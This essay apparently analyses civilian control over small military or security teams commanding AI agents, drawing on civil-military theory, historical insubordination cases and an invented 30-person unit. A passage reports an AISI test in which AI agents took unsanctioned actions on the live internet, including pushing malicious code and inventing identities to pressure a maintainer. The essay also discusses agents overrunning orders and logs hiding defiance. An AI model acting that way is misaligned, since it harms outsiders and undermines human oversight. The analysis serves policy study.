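# Civilian control of AI systems held by small military or security teams: how defiance could arise and what could prevent it

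## Civilian control and small teams with powerful AI

Civilian control of the military means that an elected government, a legislature and the courts decide policy, and the armed forces and security services carry it out even when they disagree. Long-standing democracies mostly take this for granted, although it requires armed people to obey people who are usually unarmed. Law, pay and habit help to keep it in place, and so does the number of people needed to defy it. A general who wanted to turn an army against its government would need colonels to pass on the order, soldiers to surround the parliament, and signallers, drivers and mechanics to keep them there. Any of these people might refuse, stall or warn somebody.

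Artificial intelligence could weaken the protection against defiance that comes from needing many people to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that even dictators rely on other people to fight, govern and produce. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would no longer have to win those people over. The same reasoning applies to a command team, the small group of officers or officials who can give orders to a powerful AI system. A team of a few dozen might do work that once took thousands of soldiers, analysts and officials. It is much less clear what would make such a team follow government policy than what makes an army do so.

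### Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver

Two American books still frame most of the academic discussion. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington contrasted two ways for civilians to control the military. Under subjective control, civilians make the military resemble themselves: a party, a class or one branch of government fills the officer corps with its own people, or supervises it closely, and trusts it because it is theirs. Huntington disliked this, partly because civilians disagree among themselves and each faction tries to gain control of the army to use it against the others. Under objective control, civilians leave officers a sphere of their own, with its own culture and standards, and officers stay out of politics in return. Huntington expected this arrangement to produce both firmer civilian control and better armies (as summarised in Kasurak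 2020, *Huntington in Canada*).

The bargain has a weak point in how it defines professionalism. According to the account of Huntington in the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms*, a professional military obeys civilian authority, and a military that does not obey is not professional. But if obedience is part of the definition, professionalism cannot also be the cause of obedience, and the theory does little to help a minister predict whether the officers will obey next year. Canada is also a difficult case for Huntington. Kasurak writes that the Canadian forces have argued for objective control since 1963, while politicians and the country largely paid little attention to what the military wanted. Even so, civilians stayed in charge throughout.

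The sociologist Morris Janowitz gave a different answer in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He doubted that officers could keep to a purely military sphere in an age of nuclear weapons and limited wars, when a small tactical choice could have large political effects. For civilian control, he looked to the ties between the armed forces and society. Citizen soldiers come from civilian life, expect to return to it, and bring its values into the military, so they are hard to use against their fellow citizens.

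In *The Civil-military Problematique*, the political scientist Feaver (1996) described the problem behind both books as a paradox. A country needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask of it and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise, but a military that can repel an invader can also seize the capital. Civilians can protect themselves from their own army by keeping it weak, but this leaves them more vulnerable to foreign armies. Feaver thought neither Huntington nor Janowitz had an attractive solution for the years after the Cold War, and he objected especially to how heavily both relied on professionalism.

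His objection is stronger when AI systems do the work. Huntington and Janowitz both make control depend on people's values, either an officer's ethic or a soldier's attachment to home. A unit that has handed most of its jobs to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) has few people left whom these values could restrain, and the agents have only what their developers trained into them. A ministry could still choose the remaining officers with great care, but a bad choice would be much more dangerous than in an army of 200,000, where a disloyal colonel is surrounded by loyal ones.

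In a later book, *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver held that civilians have a "right to be wrong". A minister who rejects good military advice and picks a worse policy still has a claim to obedience, because voters can dismiss the minister but not the general. Officers may know best how likely a defeat is, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk the country should accept, or for what purpose. Other people do die from the minister's mistakes, but the alternative gives a veto to armed people who feel sure they are right, as many do.

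Capable AI makes this principle harder to uphold. A team whose systems forecast the course of a campaign better than the minister can will often be right when it disagrees, and will know it. Risa Brooks, a political scientist at Marquette University, argued in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* that civilian officials may find it hard to challenge arguments that military leaders base on AI, and that this gap in knowledge creates new openings for shirking, Feaver's word for the military doing anything other than what civilians want. Civilians must keep the right to be wrong even when their advisers have better AI, because otherwise civilian control would last only as long as civilians were cleverer than the people they command.

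### Obedience to a constitution and obedience to a leader

Civilian leaders' right to be wrong allows them to choose foolish policies but not illegal ones, so it matters who counts as civilian authority. Civilian authority consists of the elected government, the legislature and the courts together, each with its constitutional powers. A president or prime minister is part of civilian authority and can act against the rest of it.

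On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on grounds that E-International Relations (2025) called legally unsound, and sent elite military units to the National Assembly and the election commission. The attempt failed after the assembly voted to lift martial law. A soldier who followed all of Yoon's orders that night would have been obeying the elected civilian commander-in-chief while helping to overthrow civilian control. Yoon attempted an executive coup, in which a sitting head of government seizes unlawful power.

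American military oaths reflect this difference. Officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted personnel also swear to defend the Constitution, but they promise in addition to obey the orders of the president and of their officers, under regulations and military law.

Disputes within civilian authority can be less clear-cut than the Korean one. In 2023 Israeli reservists, including members of air force, cyber and technology units, refused to train or report for duty in protest against the government's plan to reform the judiciary. They believed they were defending the courts. But the government was elected and was putting the plan through parliament, and the Supreme Court struck down part of it only in January 2024. Refusal on those grounds looks closer to disagreement with a policy than to refusal of an illegal order, even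 for someone who thinks the policy was terrible. Some of these reservists were specialists whom a state cannot quickly replace, and such people have leverage out of proportion to their number even without AI agents.

### How a small team could come to hold such systems

One route is a single national project, in which a government gathers researchers, computers and money for advanced AI into one programme. It might do this to outpace a rival state, or because development has become too expensive for several competitors. Davidson and colleagues expect a leading project to pull further ahead once AI systems surpass human experts at AI research, because the systems would speed up work on their successors. No group outside the project would then be advanced enough to check the claims of the officials in charge or defend against their tools. The researchers therefore advise governments to avoid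 centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

Restricted access can produce the same result without any merger. If several companies build comparable systems and one turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, officials have a strong reason to limit its use to a short list of people. Each name they remove lowers the risk of theft or misuse by an outsider, but it also leaves more power with those who remain. When only a few people can use the most capable AI systems, the situation is called exclusive access. Security officers will often want to shorten the list while people who worry about coups want to lengthen it, and both will have good reasons.

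Davidson and colleagues estimate how much labour such a list might command. They start with a projection by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company will have computers capable of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. They divide this by estimates of the computation in a human brain, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems got as much out of each operation as brains do, one company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). This range is too wide to rely on as a forecast, but even at the low end, 30 people sharing the copies equally would have more than 30,000 each.

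The last route is probably the most likely in the near term. A secret unit automates its own staff's work one job at a time, and becomes a small team with large powers without any minister deciding to create one. It may do this because it wants fewer people to know its secrets, or because it cannot hire. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who says the US defence department is short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000.

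Some of these jobs are clerical, and few people would connect them with civilian control. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a trial in which AI will help manage how the department classifies its documents. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department is also testing agents on part of its paperwork for authorising new software. Neither trial is sinister, but using AI for this work could weaken a human check, because a clerk who classifies a file has usually read some of it and an official who authorises software can ask what it is for.

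Commanders could also lose their place in the chain of command. Brooks, in War on the Rocks, imagines a brigade commander who tells a machine to "protect the force", bypassing the junior commanders who now arrange the defence. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, add that as systems act more independently, human authority moves towards design and programming and spreads across designers, commanders and operators. A command team therefore includes any engineer who can rewrite an AI system's standing instructions, even one with low rank and no formal command, because rewriting them gives the system orders.

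None of these routes leads to a coup with the AI of early 2025. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the danger depends on systems far more capable than those that existed then.

### Military use by late 2026

The best-documented case is the United States. In December 2025 the defence department introduced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to offer commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than 100,000 custom agents. The versions that went live in August handle unclassified material, and much of the work is planning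 documents, logistics and travel forms.

Classified work has moved in the same direction. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that eight companies agreed in May to put their AI on the department's classified networks. Before that, only one supplier was authorised for the most highly classified networks, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

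The US military also uses AI well beyond office work. The software company Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data on a map and helps staff pick targets. Every US combatant command uses it, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, interviewed by Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). During the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude within Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Kane and Chaudhry write, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

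The department has since stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on its use, but the change took longer than planned. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a deadline of late August, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a migration still under way in September. Staff were using Claude until about a week before the department announced in October that it had stopped, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a BBC report, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former defence official, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven.

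It is hard to establish how many people Maven replaces because the figures come from Palantir, which sells it. In March its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. In October, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he said that 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks to plan and now take one person four hours. The old effort comes to at least 300 person-months in his March account and about 23 in his October one. A large saving is plausible, but neither figure is reliable enough to build on. Both also count only planners, although the strikes still had to be delivered by aircrews, sailors and munitions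 handlers, who could all have refused.

No published case shows a military or intelligence team using AI to defy its government. The overrun on Claude does not qualify, since the explanation on record is technical and the department says it has complied. Most American deployment so far has not been exclusive, with well over a million users and several competing suppliers. But Kane and Chaudhry warn that without more investment in policy, staff and infrastructure, serious adoption will stay limited to a handful of early-adopter offices, which would concentrate skill even where access is open. The lack of published cases is only moderately reassuring, because these systems are new and a secret unit that used them to mislead its minister would not disclose it.

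### An invented example: thirty people in a defence ministry

No real case exists, so this section uses an invented one. Suppose the defence ministry of a medium-sized democracy has a unit of 30 people: a director, two deputies, 15 operators who work in shifts, six engineers, four intelligence analysts and two lawyers. They command several thousand AI agents, all copies of one model that the ministry bought from a commercial developer and runs on its own computers. Some of the agents search foreign networks for weaknesses and break into them when ordered. Others fly several hundred armed drones from three air bases, where ordinary ground crews charge and arm the aircraft.

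The unit answers to the defence minister, who sets its policy and approves its operations, and to a legislative committee, which votes on its budget and questions the director in closed session four times a year. Its agents cannot and need not do everything that 240,000 American cyber staff do, but the unit is still well beyond anything a government has publicly admitted to having.

Suppose the minister orders the unit to end an operation inside a neighbouring country's power grid. The director thinks the order is a serious mistake, tells the minister that the operation is over, and leaves forty agents in place. Or suppose the minister is about to lose an election and privately asks the director for a way into the election commission's computers. In a large organisation, many people would see either plan before it was carried out. Here the director might need only two engineers and the operators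 on one night shift. The rest of the unit might not find out until the committee does, and the committee might never find out.

Several questions about the unit are still open: how many of its 30 members must consent before an order takes effect, what the agents will refuse to do, whether any other body has comparable systems, and who outside the unit may read the logs.

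## Forms of defiance, from slow compliance to a coup

Insubordination means defying a lawful order or policy of civilian authority, and most of it is far less dramatic than a coup. The invented director who lied about the power-grid operation threatened nobody, but the lie still took away a decision that belonged to the minister. The table ranks six forms of defiance, from mildest to gravest, by how much of the government's power to decide each one takes away.

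| Form of defiance | Example in the invented unit of 30 |
|---|---|
| Steering the options | The director offers the minister three plans and makes sure that only one is workable |
| Delay | The minister orders a change of targets, and the engineers spend five months testing it |
| Withheld information | The director leaves an operation out of the quarterly briefing to the legislative committee |
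| Open refusal | The director tells the minister that the unit will not end the power-grid operation |
| Unauthorised action | The director sends agents into a network that the minister has put off limits |
| Seizure of power | The unit uses its agents and drones to remove the government |

This ordering is only a rough guide to severity. Delay during a war can do more harm than open refusal over a training schedule. Secrecy also matters, because a minister can respond to an open refusal the same day but to a false report only after someone exposes it.

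### Steering, delay and silence

In 2021 Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben accused American generals of shaping decisions before civilians could make them. They wrote that unelected officers "limit or engineer civilians' options" and slow down policies they dislike. Kori Schake, who directs foreign and defence policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called these charges serious in *The Process Is Working* (2021), though as her title suggests she was less worried. Schake (2025), in *Can America’s trust in its military survive the present moment?*, gives the charge some support by noting that Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden all believed the military was trying to limit their ability to carry out their preferred policies.

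The three presidents' suspicions are hard to prove, because an officer who leaves a plan off the list may honestly think it a bad plan. Feaver and Kohn, in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that senior officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, so some of them probably steer civilian decisions without noticing. A team with AI could do this more easily. If the team's agents compare 500 possible operations overnight and the director picks three to show the minister, the minister has no staff who could find the other 497.

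Delay has a clearer case. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, by Maurer, a law professor and former army lawyer, cites General George McClellan, who disobeyed President Lincoln's direct orders to begin operations in the American Civil War. In October 1862, after the battle of Antietam, Lincoln told him to cross the Potomac and attack. McClellan asked for horses, supplies and time, and his army began to cross almost three weeks later. Lincoln dismissed him in November. Delay is hard to punish because officers can usually point to a real obstacle, as McClellan could.

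Robert Sprague's memories of 1957 suggest how information can fail to reach a civilian. Sprague helped direct the Gaither Committee, which advised President Eisenhower on nuclear defence, and he recalled the episode in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert Sprague, 1986* (1986). On a visit to Strategic Air Command, which flew the American nuclear bombers, he had concluded that the bombers could not strike back if the first warning came when Soviet planes were already approaching. At a lunch that November, he told this to James Douglas, the civilian secretary of the air force. Douglas answered that at least 168 bombers would survive. Sprague replied that they would take off without full crews, enough fuel or any weapons, and General Curtis LeMay, who was also at the lunch, said that Sprague was correct.

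If Sprague remembered the lunch accurately, Secretary Douglas did not know that his bombers could not do what national policy required, but General LeMay did. LeMay may have kept it from him, or Douglas may never have asked. A minister responsible for several thousand AI agents would have to think of many more questions than Douglas had to.

### Open refusal and unauthorised action

General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War. In December 1950 President Truman ordered commanders to get Washington's approval before making public statements on policy. In March 1951, while Truman was preparing a ceasefire proposal, MacArthur issued his own statement, in which he hinted at a wider war against China. In April a congressman read out a letter in which MacArthur backed a strategy the administration had rejected. Truman dismissed him on 11 April.

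People still argue about whether the dismissal was wise, and about whether MacArthur broke orders on military operations as well as the order on public statements. Truman's right to dismiss him is much less controversial. Because MacArthur had defied him in public, Truman knew about the defiance and could act within days. Schake calls MacArthur's defiance the only example of wartime insubordination in American history, which is hard to reconcile with McClellan's behaviour in 1862.

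Sprague also told a much graver story about LeMay. He said that on the September 1957 visit he asked the general why the bombers' vulnerability did not worry him. LeMay took him to a room where messages came in from American aircraft flying around and over the Soviet Union. LeMay said this intelligence would show him if the Soviets were massing planes for an attack, and he would then destroy them on the ground. Sprague objected that this was not national policy. LeMay agreed, but said, "it's my policy."

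The evidence for this remark is thin. Sprague was alone with LeMay and gave this account 29 years later. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist on the same visit, remembered LeMay saying that his job was to let the president change his mind, which would leave the decision with the president. Sprague answered that Wiesner had not been in the room. LeMay had also moved to a post in Washington that July, so by September someone else formally commanded the bombers. The summary of Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986) mentions the discovery that the air force kept a first-strike capability despite official policy, but this does not show that it planned to use that capability without orders.

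At most, then, LeMay stated an intention that he never carried out. His reported position still matters because he had his own warning system and his own means of attack, and could have acted on a warning without asking anyone in Washington. A command team would be in the same position if its agents both detected threats and responded to them.

General John Lavelle's case involves actions as well as words, and it is harder to judge. Lavelle ran the American air war in Vietnam from 1971. The rules allowed his aircraft to strike air defences in North Vietnam only in reaction to hostile fire or radar. Between November 1971 and March 1972 his crews flew more than 20 missions against targets that had not provoked them, and some of the reports falsely described enemy fire. Lonnie Franks, a sergeant who debriefed the crews, wrote to a senator. The air force recalled Lavelle, and he retired in April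 1972 with two stars instead of four.

Lavelle maintained that his superiors had encouraged him to read the rules loosely and that he had never ordered anyone to lie. White House recordings published decades later helped his case. They showed that President Nixon had approved a looser reading in February 1972 and said privately that June that he did not want Lavelle to become a scapegoat. But the strikes had begun months before Nixon's approval, and permission to bomb would not explain the false reports. In 2010 President Obama nominated Lavelle to have his rank restored, but the Senate did not confirm the nomination. If Nixon wanted the strikes carried out and hidden, Lavelle was obeying one part of civilian authority while misleading another, as officials did again in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

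The case came out because the false reports had to pass through Sergeant Franks, who objected to them. If AI agents compile a unit's mission reports, there might be no person in that job to object.

The most extreme form of defiance is a coup, in which armed people replace the government, as the Chilean armed forces did in September 1973. Schake notes that the American military has never made an organised attempt at one, and milder defiance does not usually lead to one. MacArthur, for example, went home when Truman dismissed him. Officers who do seize power often believe they are rescuing the country. Maurer cites the political scientist Samuel Finer, who argued in *The Man on Horseback* (1962) that professional pride can itself encourage a takeover. Officers who see themselves as the nation's custodians may decide that politicians are misusing them.

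### When defiance pays

In *Armed Servants*, Feaver explains such behaviour with a principal-agent model, a tool that economists use for employers who cannot watch their workers all day. The civilians are the principal, who wants something done, and the military is the agent that is supposed to do it. Civilians choose how closely to watch, and the military weighs what it would gain by shirking against the risk of getting caught and punished. In simplified form, a team shirks when

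G > p × F

where G is the team's gain from shirking, p is the probability that civilians detect it, and F is the punishment that follows.

Suppose the director values continuing the power-grid operation at 10 and counts dismissal and disgrace as a loss of 40. Only the ratio of these numbers matters. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected punishment is 4, so the director comes out 6 ahead by deceiving the minister. At 40%, the expected punishment is 16, and the director comes out 6 behind. To deter this director, the chance of detection must exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

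AI could lower the chance of detection below that threshold by reducing the number of people who know. Suppose each person who knows of the deception has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If all 30 members of the unit know, the chance is 26%, just above the threshold. If only four know, it falls to about 4%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

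Even people who know about defiance may not report it. Sprague believed he had heard a general announce a private nuclear policy, but he told nobody, partly because he was relieved that someone would act.

AI could also make defiance easier to detect. Agents can leave a record of every command, which the drivers and clerks of older armies did not. A government with its own copy of those records and its own tools for reading them might watch a small team more closely than it watched an army. If the team keeps the only copy or can edit the records, the government is worse off than it was before AI.

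Dependence on the team lowers the other side of the inequality, the expected punishment. A minister who catches the director shirking may decide not to punish, because no one else can run the agents and the country needs them. Let r be the chance that a government punishes what it detects. The expected punishment is then p × r × 40. If r is 50%, the chance of detection must exceed 50% to deter shirking. If r is 20%, the expected punishment is only 8 even when detection is certain, and the director still gains by shirking. The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude from Maven gives some idea of how long such dependence can last.

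Popularity can protect the military in a similar way. Maurer cites surveys in which a surprisingly large share of Americans thought that presidents should follow military advice on the use of force regardless of their own judgement. A secret unit has no public following, but ministers who have relied on its successes may protect it. Disobedience may also be forgiven if it succeeds. Sprague explained his silence partly by saying that a general who disobeys is a hero if he wins and a bum if he loses. If a director expects an 80% chance of success, and expects no punishment after a success, the expected loss is again 8, even if detection is certain.

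The model fits quiet shirking better than it fits a coup. Detecting a shirker a month late is still useful, but people who seize power remove whoever would have punished them, so detection helps only if it comes in time to stop them. The model also leaves out many of the reasons people obey. An officer who would feel ashamed to deceive a minister gains less from doing it, and may refuse however small the risk. Civilians cannot measure shame, but they can do something about detection and dependence.

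### Schake's two tests and the 30-person unit

Schake judges the health of American civil-military relations by whether the president can fire military leaders with impunity and whether the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. She thinks the American military easily passes both tests.

The invented unit passes the dismissal test on paper, since the minister can remove the director with a letter, but the minister also needs someone who can take over. When Truman dismissed MacArthur, General Matthew Ridgway already commanded the ground forces in Korea, and the army took his orders. The unit may have no such successor. If the director wrote the agents' standing instructions, holds the only credentials that can change them, and has never let a deputy run a major operation, the director would keep part of that power after being dismissed. The minister could test for this in advance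 by suspending the director's access for a month each year while somebody else commands.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, recommends a related exercise in which operators practise keeping essential functions going without the AI, so that withdrawing its authority always remains practical. In Feaver's terms, this practice makes the government more likely to punish the defiance it detects.

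It is harder to check whether the unit will carry out a policy it dislikes. Journalists can see whether an army has obeyed an order to withdraw from a province, but when the minister orders the unit out of a power grid, the evidence that it left is a message from the director. *Eurasia Review* describes how such an order could fail even if everyone is loyal. An operator suspends an AI system's authority and the main screen confirms the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through another service. The minister could not tell this kind of fault from a lie by the director. Civilians therefore need records that neither the team nor its agents can alter, and people outside the unit who know how to read them.

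A unit can also pass both of Schake's tests and still be dangerous, because they concern obedience to a leader. An article in Lawfare applied them to the Trump administration's firing of several military leaders and judge advocates general, the services' top lawyers, and counted the lack of complaint from the ranks as a pass. But these lawyers advise on whether orders are legal, so a head of government preparing an executive coup would also want to remove them, and officers who accepted this in silence would pass for the same reason. Schake's principles are broader than her tests, holding that the military owes loyalty to the Constitution and is subordinate to Congress as well as to the president. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why the U.S. Military Has Never Threatened Civilian Governance*, a review of her book, asks what civilian leaders owe in return. For the invented unit, one modest answer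 would be a rule that the minister must tell the legislative committee before removing either of the unit's lawyers.

### Defiance, lawful refusal, AI overreach and supplier refusal

Suppose the minister orders the unit to enter a foreign telephone company's network, and by the next morning the result is not what the minister ordered. This could have at least four explanations, each calling for a different response.

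The director may have stalled because the operation seemed unwise. This is defiance by the team, however good the director's judgement was, because the minister has the right to make the decision, even if it is wrong.

Alternatively, the director may have declined the order because the unit's lawyers found it illegal. This is lawful refusal, and it protects civilian authority as a whole, including the legislature that made the law, against the official who gave the order.

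Disagreement with a policy does not give an officer the same right. *What Discord Follows* (Cohn, Margulies and Robinson, 2019) retells Huntington's story of a German officer in the Second World War who thought his government was wrong but felt bound to obey it, and who walked into Polish machine-gun fire. Huntington seems to have embellished the story, and Schake's principles allow an officer to resign instead. One colonel's resignation hardly weakens an army, but the unit is small, and if all six of its engineers resigned on the same day, they might stop the policy altogether.

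A third possibility is that the agents did something nobody had told them to do. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, call it "insubordination by algorithm" when an AI system does something unexpected and exceeds its commander's intent. The phrase is misleading because insubordination implies knowingly defying an order.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an example in its *Incident Report* (August 2026). AISI staff had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and run it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public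 software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The rate of 10 in 122 cannot be applied to a defence ministry, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some instructions contained errors that made the challenge look impossible by the intended route, although agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI cannot yet say when they understood that their targets were real. *Eurasia Review* adds that on 9 October Anthropic described further unintended actions by its Claude models, several of them in ordinary use, with minimal effects.

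According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish the task their operators had given them, but by means the operators would have forbidden. *Eurasia Review* treats the episode as unauthorised activity followed by containment, and reserves "loss of control" for cases where the responsible people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain such actions in time. A minister who learned of something similar in the unit would need to find the fault and narrow the agents' permissions before considering whether to dismiss anyone.

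If everybody knows that agents sometimes overrun their orders, a dishonest director could let them do so on purpose and report a malfunction. MacArthur instead shifted responsibility upward in 1932, when veterans demanding early payment of a bonus were camping in Washington. President Hoover had the army clear an area downtown. Maurer writes that MacArthur twice brushed aside messages from the White House telling him to halt, crossed the Anacostia River and burned the veterans' camp. He then praised Hoover's decision to the press, which made it hard for Hoover to disown what had happened. In his memoirs, MacArthur wrote that he had discretion about whether to stop and that the veterans started the fire. A director could blame AI agents, which would not publish their own account of events.

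The remaining explanation is that the supplier refused. The ministry runs the model on its own computers, but the operation may need an update, and the developer, which is outside the chain of command, may decline to provide one for that use. A company that states its limits openly and keeps to its contract is making a commercial and perhaps a moral choice, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The government can argue with the company, change the law or buy elsewhere. Secretly altering the model to frustrate an order would be much closer to sabotage. An AI system that declines an order because of its training is a different case, since perhaps neither the team nor the supplier made a decision at the time.

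### Two hard cases

Maurer imagines a president who, weeks before an election, wants to deploy troops against mostly non-violent protests. The president orders new rules that would let the troops use lethal force to protect property, and tells a General Arthur to send military police, intelligence and aviation units into the cities. The president has not invoked the Insurrection Act, the usual legal basis for such a deployment. The Justice Department has drafted an opinion that the plan is lawful, while defence department lawyers have doubts but refuse to put them in writing. The case is loosely based on events of 2020 and the position of General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

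Arthur has a duty to refuse the order if it is illegal, but refusing it is defiance if it is legal. He does not know which it is: he is not a judge, the law presumes that orders are lawful, and his lawyers disagree. Sincere appeals to the Constitution will not settle the matter either. Maurer counts 22 generals and admirals, nearly all retired, who criticised the handling of protests in June 2020, and most of them invoked the Constitution. In May 2021, 124 retired officers also invoked it when they alleged election fraud and denounced the Biden administration.

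It is easier to judge how Arthur refuses. Civilian authority still makes the decision if he gives the president and Congress his legal reasons in writing, keeps his troops in barracks and accepts a court's ruling, but he makes it himself if he reports that the troops are on their way and quietly holds them back. Refusing openly has a serious drawback, because the president can replace him within the hour with somebody who will obey. Maurer proposes a limited "safe harbour" law, in which Congress would check the president's discretion and give officers guidance before a crisis. Such a law would do less for a secret team unless it also gave the director somebody outside the ministry to tell.

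General John C. Frémont's 1861 case is hard in another way, because many people would now say that he was right. Lincoln gave him command of the Union's western forces and told him to use his own judgement. Frémont declared martial law, ordered the execution of captured guerrillas and proclaimed the emancipation of slaves in Missouri. Lincoln was trying to keep slave-holding Kentucky out of the Confederacy and was not ready for emancipation. He wrote calmly to Frémont to explain why the orders were unwise, but Frémont did not withdraw them. Lincoln then publicly countermanded them and later removed him. In a letter to a senator, Lincoln described the proclamation as "simply 'dictatorship'", because it assumed that a general might do anything he pleased.

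Nobody had ordered Frémont to do anything illegal, so this was not lawful refusal. He had made policy without the authority to do so, even though his policy on slavery was the better one. But Lincoln's instructions were so broad that the first proclamation could pass for an honest misreading of them until Lincoln's letter.

The same reasoning helps with AI agents. Suppose the minister tells the director to do whatever is necessary to protect the country's power supply, and the agents break into a neighbouring country's hospitals while trying to reach its grid. The minister is partly at fault for giving such a loose order. If the director reports the break-in and pulls the agents out as soon as it comes to light, the unit has had an accident. If the minister objects and the agents are still in the hospitals a week later because the director finds the access useful, the director is defying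 the minister, regardless of who or what started the break-in.

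## Why coups need followers, and what automation changes

The director of the invented unit could deceive the minister with the help of a few engineers, but removing the whole government would take many more people. A few officers can arrest a president, but they cannot hold the capital if the rest of the army comes to take it back. Research on coups explains fairly well why the rest of the army sometimes stays away, which helps show what would change if machines did the soldiers' work.

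### Soldiers join the side they expect to win

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that people in such a game gain by doing what others do, so they base their choices on what they expect others to do.

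In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of the book for The Strategy Bridge, political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Singh uses a standard game theory example called the battle of the sexes. In it, two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different activities, and each would rather give way than go alone. Similarly, an officer in a coup may prefer the government but fear being the only one to defend it.

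An officer's preference for one side may have little effect on which side the officer joins, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a colonel values winning with the government at 3, winning with the plotters at 1, and losing with either at −10. If q is the chance that the plotters win, the expected value of joining them is q − 10(1 − q), and the expected value of staying loyal is 3(1 − q) − 10q. Joining is the better choice once q exceeds 13/24, or about 54%, so a colonel who clearly prefers the government would still desert it if the plotters were slightly more likely than not to win.

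Each colonel has to estimate q by guessing what the other colonels will do, and they are guessing too. Plotters therefore try to convince everybody that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book *Seizing Power*. This strategy explains why plotters head for the radio station and why most coups kill few people. Officers told Singh that they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or to start a fight inside their own army.

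The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 shows that force and rank are not enough for a coup to succeed. The senior military backed the plotters, who had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. Yeltsin's side spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017).

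Orbach, a historian, still thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. In February 1936 junior Japanese officers occupied central Tokyo, and the army's leaders were divided until the emperor ordered them to put the revolt down. Officers regarded the emperor as divine, so nobody who mattered could support the rebels after that. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Rabinowitz adds that in Ghana in 1967 the plotters controlled the message but still failed, because loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them.

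These cases limit the theory more than they refute it. If the colonel valued the government's victory at 10 instead of 3, the threshold would rise from 54% to about 65%, so conviction matters. An emperor's order also changes what each person expects the others to do.

### How often coups succeed, and for whom

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) merged 14 earlier lists of coups and checked the doubtful entries against news archives and histories. They counted illegal, overt attempts by people inside the state to remove the chief executive, and classed an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa and the Americas together had 314, and Europe had 12. Attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have since become much rarer.

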